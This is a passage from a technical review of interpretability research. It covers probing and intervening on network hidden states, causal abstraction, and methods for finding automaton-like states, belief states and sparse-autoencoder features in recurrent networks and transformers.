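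Most sparse autoencoder features in random transformers responded to one or a few words, while those in trained transformers responded to a wider range, especially in later layers. Heap and colleagues claimed that average interpretability scores may fail to show anything extra that sparse autoencoders find in trained models, not that the autoencoders find nothing extra.

The structure a sparse autoencoder finds can also come from the autoencoder itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact but held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 when the researchers used features to edit the model's answers. But one version let each direction move until its cosine with its random starting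 point fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful one, so this version may have learned a good deal.

### Changing the hidden state

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the hidden state contains some information, not that the network uses it. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), an LSTM learned to predict the suffixes of Basque words. Probes could often recover the grammatical information needed for the right suffix even when the network predicted a wrong one.

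Intervening on the hidden state, by changing it along the probed direction, tests whether the network uses the probed information. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) did this with an LSTM language model, on much the same problem Elman studied with principal components. The network had to choose between verb forms such as "suggests" and "suggest" when several words separated the verb from its subject.

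They first trained probes to predict whether the subject was singular or plural. On the second layer's memory cell, the probes were right 91% of the time in sentences where the network later chose the correct verb, but only 65% of the time where it chose the wrong one. This difference was already present at the subject, before any other noun could cause confusion. The network also changed how it stored the subject's number as it read the sentence. Probes trained at the subject did poorly on later words, but probes trained at one word between the subject and verb also worked at the other words between them.

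Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened immediately after the subject. They moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error. For a logistic probe that gives probability p to "plural", the step is

h ← h + η(y − p)w

where w is the probe's weight vector, y is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and η is the step size, which they set to 0.5. The network then read the rest of the sentence normally:

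| Sentences | Correct verb without intervention | Correct verb with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Grammatical nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The predictions for other words hardly changed. This result is good evidence that the directions the probes found affect the choice of verb, which the probes' accuracy alone could not show. The intervention does not by itself make the network a better language model, because the researchers supplied the correct grammatical number for every sentence. It corrected only a third of the errors on natural sentences and a sixth on nonsense sentences. The step may have been too small, or the network may have stored number in other directions as well. Pushing the hidden state towards the wrong number, and by the same distance in random directions, would make the test stronger.

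### Maps that can match any algorithm

Researchers have extended this idea from single properties to whole algorithms. In causal abstraction, the analyst proposes an algorithm and a map that assigns each of its variables to part of the network's hidden state. In an interchange intervention, the analyst runs the network on two inputs and replaces the part assigned to one variable in the first run with the same part from the second. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change exactly as the algorithm's output would if that variable's value were replaced in the same way.

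Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under their assumptions, any network that solves a task passes the test for any algorithm that solves the same task. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that at every layer, some hidden state can produce each possible output. The map can then identify the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and choose a new hidden state that gives the required output, so the algorithm's structure comes from the map rather than the network. This is close to the observers' paradox, except that the observer also intervenes on the hidden states.

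A similar problem arises in the two-unit network even without interventions. Its hidden states after the strings 1 and 11 differ by only about 0.00000001. An unrestricted map could still label one "odd" and the other "even", which would make the network seem to track whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Casey's conditions rule out this reading because a tiny disturbance would erase the difference. A linear probe of moderate size could not separate the two states either.

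Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They had language models complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm's only variable recorded the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the interventions gave the predicted output almost every time, even in models with random weights that could not do the task. With a linear map, they came close to this only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's performance on the task during training.

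Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test meaningful again, but only if the network stores its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how complicated the map should be. Testing on new material offers some protection against memorisation. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, probably because it had memorised the familiar ones.

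Even a restricted map may not identify a single algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite 2025 work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues showing that many different algorithms can match the same network. A regular language has only one minimal automaton, so two analysts who describe a network's behaviour exactly must arrive at the same machine, but nothing guarantees that they will agree on how the network produces that behaviour. Sutter and colleagues also mention "interpretability illusions", in which, for instance, an intervention changes the output through a route that the network does not normally use.

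The effect of exchanging hidden states also depends on which continuations are tested. In the original two-unit network, exchanging the states after 0001 and 00011 does not change the answers for continuations of up to ten symbols, but it reverses both answers after eleven more 1s.

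## Looking for automata inside transformers

A recurrent network carries all its information about earlier input in one hidden state, so an analyst knows where to look for the states of an automaton. A transformer has no such vector and can use its activations for all earlier positions, so the analyst has to decide which activations count as a state and what counts as a transition. Researchers have found state-like structure in transformers trained on small artificial tasks, but some of it also appears in untrained transformers. A transformer can also predict legal next symbols almost perfectly without treating equivalent states alike.

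### What counts as a state

A transformer computes an activation vector h(t, l) for each position t and layer l. The vector initially encodes the symbol at that position. Each layer then adds an update, which can draw on the previous layer's vectors at any position up to t. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Information can therefore move to a later position only by also moving up a layer.

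The basic step of the equal-interval search is to load a hidden state, feed in a symbol and record the next hidden state. This step doesn't work in a transformer, because h(t+1, l), the vector at position t+1 in layer l, depends on earlier positions as well as on h(t, l) and the next symbol. An analyst can still record the vectors from one layer and call the change from one position to the next a transition, but the first vector may have had little influence on the second.

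A transformer can give the same answers as an automaton without carrying the automaton's state forward. To recognise strings that don't contain 000, one layer could mark every position where the last three symbols are all 0, and the next layer could check whether any position so far has the mark. This network would reject 0001111 by attending to the mark at the third symbol, whereas an automaton would stay in a rejecting state while it read the 1s.

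### Combining stretches of input

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied which algorithm transformers learn for tracking state. Their models read a sequence of rearrangements of three or five objects and predicted the objects' order after each one. The minimal automaton for this task has one state per order, so it has 6 states for three objects and 120 for five. In most of the experiments, they took a language model with 160 million parameters and trained it further on sequences of 100 rearrangements.

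A transformer that applied the rearrangements one at a time, as an automaton does, would need one layer per symbol. An associative scan needs far fewer layers. Its first layer combines each rearrangement with the one before it, the next layer combines pairs into groups of four, and so on. After l layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2ˡ rearrangements, so seven layers are enough for 100 symbols.

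The intermediate results of a scan are not automaton states. Each one specifies where a stretch of input would lead from every possible state. For the language without 000, three of these maps are:

| Stretch of input | From q1 | From q2 | From q3 | From q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | q3 | q4 | q4 | q4 |
| 10 | q2 | q2 | q2 | q4 |
| 0010 | q2 | q4 | q4 | q4 |

Applying the first row and then the second gives the third. From q1, for example, 00 leads to q3, and 10 then leads to q2. If a transformer used this algorithm, an analyst who clustered activations from a middle layer would find groups of maps instead of the four states.

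To identify the algorithm, Li and colleagues ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They copied the activations for the beginning of one sequence into the run on the other, one layer at a time, and measured how much the answer changed. If the model uses a scan, the copied part has to be about twice as long at each deeper layer to have an effect, because information about the first rearrangement has moved further along the sequence. They also trained linear probes to predict the order of the objects from each layer.

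The trained models generally fitted one of two patterns. Some matched the plain scan. Others first computed whether the combined rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, then used a scan for the rest. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. The order of the training examples alone could determine which pattern a model learned. Models with the plain scan tended to stay accurate on longer sequences.

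Two models can therefore learn the same task, with the same minimal automaton, but organise the computation differently. Li and colleagues caution that a model using one of these algorithms must show the matching pattern, but that the pattern does not prove the model uses that algorithm.

### Probabilities over hidden states

When data come from a random process, a good predictor may need to track probabilities instead of a single state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer sees only the symbols, and can summarise them in a belief state η, a row vector that gives the probability of each hidden state. After symbol x, the new belief is

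η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where the entry in row i and column j of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Its three hidden states correspond to which of these comes next. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle would have these beliefs:

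| Digits seen | 0 comes next | 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The current belief and the next symbol together determine exactly one new belief, so the beliefs form a deterministic machine. This machine can have many more states than the process that generated the data, or even infinitely many. Three rows of the table give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for later ones, much like nodes 1 and 3 of the Reber grammar.

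Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the belief state from the activations of a four-layer transformer. For a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the predictions from the last layer closely reproduced it. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It also appeared on held-out data when they fitted the regression to only 20% of the inputs. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the predictions fell at the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have created the pattern from arbitrary activations.

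Another process repeatedly emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-digit prediction. The regression failed on each layer alone but worked when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. Distances between the fitted representations closely followed the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but only loosely followed differences in the next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). An analyst who had recorded only the last layer would have missed most of this structure.

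The theory behind these experiments is computational mechanics, whose basic ideas James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989. It assigns two histories to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, which is the probabilistic counterpart of merging equivalent states. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, showed that the resulting machine, called an epsilon-machine, is the smallest machine that predicts accurately. An introduction to the field, also titled *Computational Mechanics*, explains how to build such a machine from data. If longer stretches of data keep requiring larger automata, the analyst switches to a more powerful class of machine. Blair and Pollack similarly treated a growing number of states as a sign that a network was not a finite automaton.

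The regression is a linear probe, and its labels came from a process that Shai and colleagues already knew. They did not test whether the transformer uses the encoded beliefs or examine how it updates them. The task also does not require a linear code, because a hand-built transformer predicts the 36-belief process perfectly without one.

### Recovering a transition table

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested whether activations also support a small table of states and transitions. X trained two-layer transformers on hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols. The transition probabilities were the same in all three conditions, but the symbols revealed the current state clearly in the easy condition, less clearly in the medium one and hardly at all in the hard one. All 15 models, five per condition, came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible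 prediction loss.

X grouped one layer's activations into four clusters with k-means, matched the clusters to the four hidden states using known labels, and counted the transitions between clusters on new sequences. The table gives the average divergence from the true transition probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match:

| Condition | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled states | Random states |
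|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

Without the untrained control, the easy condition would have looked like the clearest success. Kolen's objection to cluster trees applies here too, because the symbols reveal so much about the state that an untrained network preserves nearly the same transitions as a trained one. Only the medium condition gives good evidence that training improved the transitions.

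X also found that linear probes recovered belief states about as well from untrained transformers as from trained ones, and that the last four symbols predicted those states as well or better. An accurate linear map to belief states therefore does not establish that a network learned them. These findings do not overturn the results of Shai and colleagues, who used different processes and saw the fractal emerge during training.

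X then tested the clusters by changing activations. In the easy condition, replacing an activation with one from a different cluster changed the output much more than replacing it with one from the same cluster. The difference was smaller in the medium condition, and there was almost none in the hard one. X also replaced an activation with the centre of a chosen cluster and measured the divergence between the output and the true symbol probabilities for the corresponding state. In the easy condition, the divergence fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the right cluster but rose to 0.938 with a wrong one. In the hard condition, the right and wrong clusters had almost the same effect.

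Recovery could fail in the hard condition even if the transformers predicted almost optimally, because they did not need four distinct states to do so. Even an ideal observer's best guess at the hidden state would have been right only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### Testing for equivalent states

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested only a model's predictions, so they did not have to decide which activations form a state. They assumed that a known automaton determines which sequences are legal. A common test checks whether the model's top prediction for the next symbol is legal, but a model can pass without tracking the state. In the language without 000, for example, a 1 is always legal, so a model that always predicted 1 would score 100%.

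Longer continuations are more revealing. States q1 and q2 both allow either symbol next, but 00 is legal only from q1. Vafa and colleagues call the set of shortest continuations that are legal from one state and illegal from another the boundary between them. Here the boundary contains only 00. They used such continuations in two tests:

- Compression takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both.
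- Distinction takes two sequences that lead to different states and compares the model's boundary with the true one.

For distinction, they calculated

recall = |B ∩ Dₘ| / |B|

precision = |Bₘ ∩ D| / |Bₘ|

where B is the true boundary and D is the set of all continuations, of any length, that are legal only after the first sequence. Bₘ and Dₘ are the same sets according to the model. In the maps experiment below, a continuation counted as allowed if the model gave each of its symbols a probability above 1%.

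Their main experiment used taxi journeys through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Transformers read an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east", and learned to predict the next direction. A state is the current intersection together with the destination. The journeys were either shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, or random walks:

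| Training journeys | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The usual tests suggested that all three transformers knew the map. They made a few errors, which rounding hides in the first column. The model trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly but often treated the same state differently depending on the route to it. Its compression score was 100% when continuations were only one turn long, so the inconsistencies appeared only in longer continuations. An automaton that matched this model exactly would need more states than the real map.

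Some of the low scores reflect the training data. A model trained only on shortest paths should give legal but wasteful turns a low probability, which lowers its score on the test. Compression is also strict, because a single disagreement about a continuation gives a pair of sequences a score of zero. But scattered errors do not seem to explain the whole result. When Vafa and colleagues drew a street map from the random-walk model's directions, it contained impossible streets, including some that would have to pass over others. A map drawn from correct directions, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much more accurate.

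The tests also helped predict how well a model would cope with detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a random 10% of turns with other legal ones, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 8% for the model trained on shortest paths but stayed near 100% for the model trained on random walks. They found the same contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0% on the compression test and soon made illegal moves when the researchers replaced some of its moves. One trained on synthetic games scored 98% and coped well with the replacements.

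They also gave large language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved all the fully specified puzzles but passed the compression test for only 21% of the states sampled. The best of the eight models tested reached 53%.

### Features that activate one another

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found automaton-like behaviour without looking for states. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a one-layer transformer and focused on a set of 4,096 features. Each feature responds to certain text and makes certain next tokens (words or parts of words) more likely. When the model generates one of these tokens, it becomes part of the input and may activate another feature, which makes further tokens more likely. They compare groups of features linked in this way to finite-state automata.

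A feature for base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, makes the model more likely to produce base64 text. That text would keep the feature active, like an automaton state with a transition to itself. However, these transitions happen through the generated text rather than a hidden state. Bricken and colleagues point out that the features interact because of patterns in the text the model learned to predict, not because the model learned them to work together. Such a system of features is therefore better evidence about the text the model produces than about a machine inside it.

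Several features of a sparse autoencoder can be active at once, so they do not divide the activation space into cells. The analyst still chooses how many features to learn, and this choice affects the result. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 when they learned 512 features, but three when they learned 4,096: one mainly for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. They argue that the exact number matters less than it seems, because a smaller set summarises a larger one. Surplus clusters in automaton extraction are similarly harmless if minimisation can merge them, but there is no equivalent procedure for features.

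Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, described features with written rules instead of example texts. They studied the attention layers of GPT-2 small, which combine information from different positions. One feature responds to "then" when "If" appeared earlier. Another responds to the end of a web address unless the address contains "twitter", an exception that a list of strongly activating examples would not reveal. About 100 rules like the one for "If" and "then" described most features well, though they worked less well in later layers.

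### From hidden states to programs

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, which converts a trained recurrent network into a Python program. Of the modern methods, it is the closest to the extraction work of the 1990s. MIPS searches for a small network that performs a task without error, then simplifies the network's weights. Next, it groups the hidden states, writes the network's update as a lookup table, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

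For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, the output digit and the carry. At each step, the program takes the next digit of each number and the current carry. It outputs 1 when an odd number of these three bits are 1, and carries 1 when at least two are. This is the usual method of adding column by column.

MIPS can also recognise hidden states that form a lattice, with each point at Ak + b, where A is a fixed matrix, b is a fixed vector and k is a list of integers. In a network that adds the last two numbers, k contains those two numbers. This one formula covers every pair of numbers, each of which would need its own state in a finite automaton.

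MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Some of MIPS's failures occurred because noise put a few wrong numbers in the lookup table. Others, such as finding the most common number so far, occurred because the network stored information in continuous quantities, which violated the assumption that it was a finite-state machine. Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program was always right. Since the networks were also always right in testing, the programs agreed with them on inputs like those tested, but the two could still differ on longer inputs.

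### Descent and resemblance

The reference lists show which of these researchers acknowledged the earlier work:

| Work | Earlier work it cites |
|---|---|
| X | Cleeremans and colleagues (1989), Omlin and Giles (1996), Weiss and colleagues (2018) |
| Friedman and colleagues | Andrews and colleagues' 1995 survey, Jacobsson's review, Weiss and colleagues (2018) |
| Shai and colleagues | Computational mechanics, but no extraction from recurrent networks in the 1990s |
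| Li and colleagues; Vafa and colleagues; Michaud and colleagues | No extraction from recurrent networks in the 1990s |

X's citations link it directly to earlier work, but only in one sentence. Friedman and colleagues place their rules in the tradition of rule extraction. They did not look for automata because they think automata suit recurrent networks, while attention allows a richer range of patterns.

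Michaud and colleagues use clusters and lookup tables much as the older methods did, but their references give no evidence that they took the approach from there. Vafa and colleagues and the extraction researchers both draw on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s, which states that any two states of a minimal automaton differ on some continuation. Vafa and colleagues derive their tests from it. Missing citations do not rule out indirect influence, for instance through later work on probes.

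Causal tests are the clearest advance in method. Elman inferred from plots how his network remembered grammatical number, whereas Li and colleagues and X changed activations and measured the effect on the output. Sparse autoencoders also work at a scale that grids could not reach. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors and learned up to 131,072 features. But when researchers have tested transformers for explicit states, they have usually known the answer in advance. X supplied the correct number of states, Shai and colleagues the correct beliefs, and Vafa and colleagues the correct automaton. In 1992, Giles and colleagues recovered a ten-state grammar they had not seen, without any of this information.
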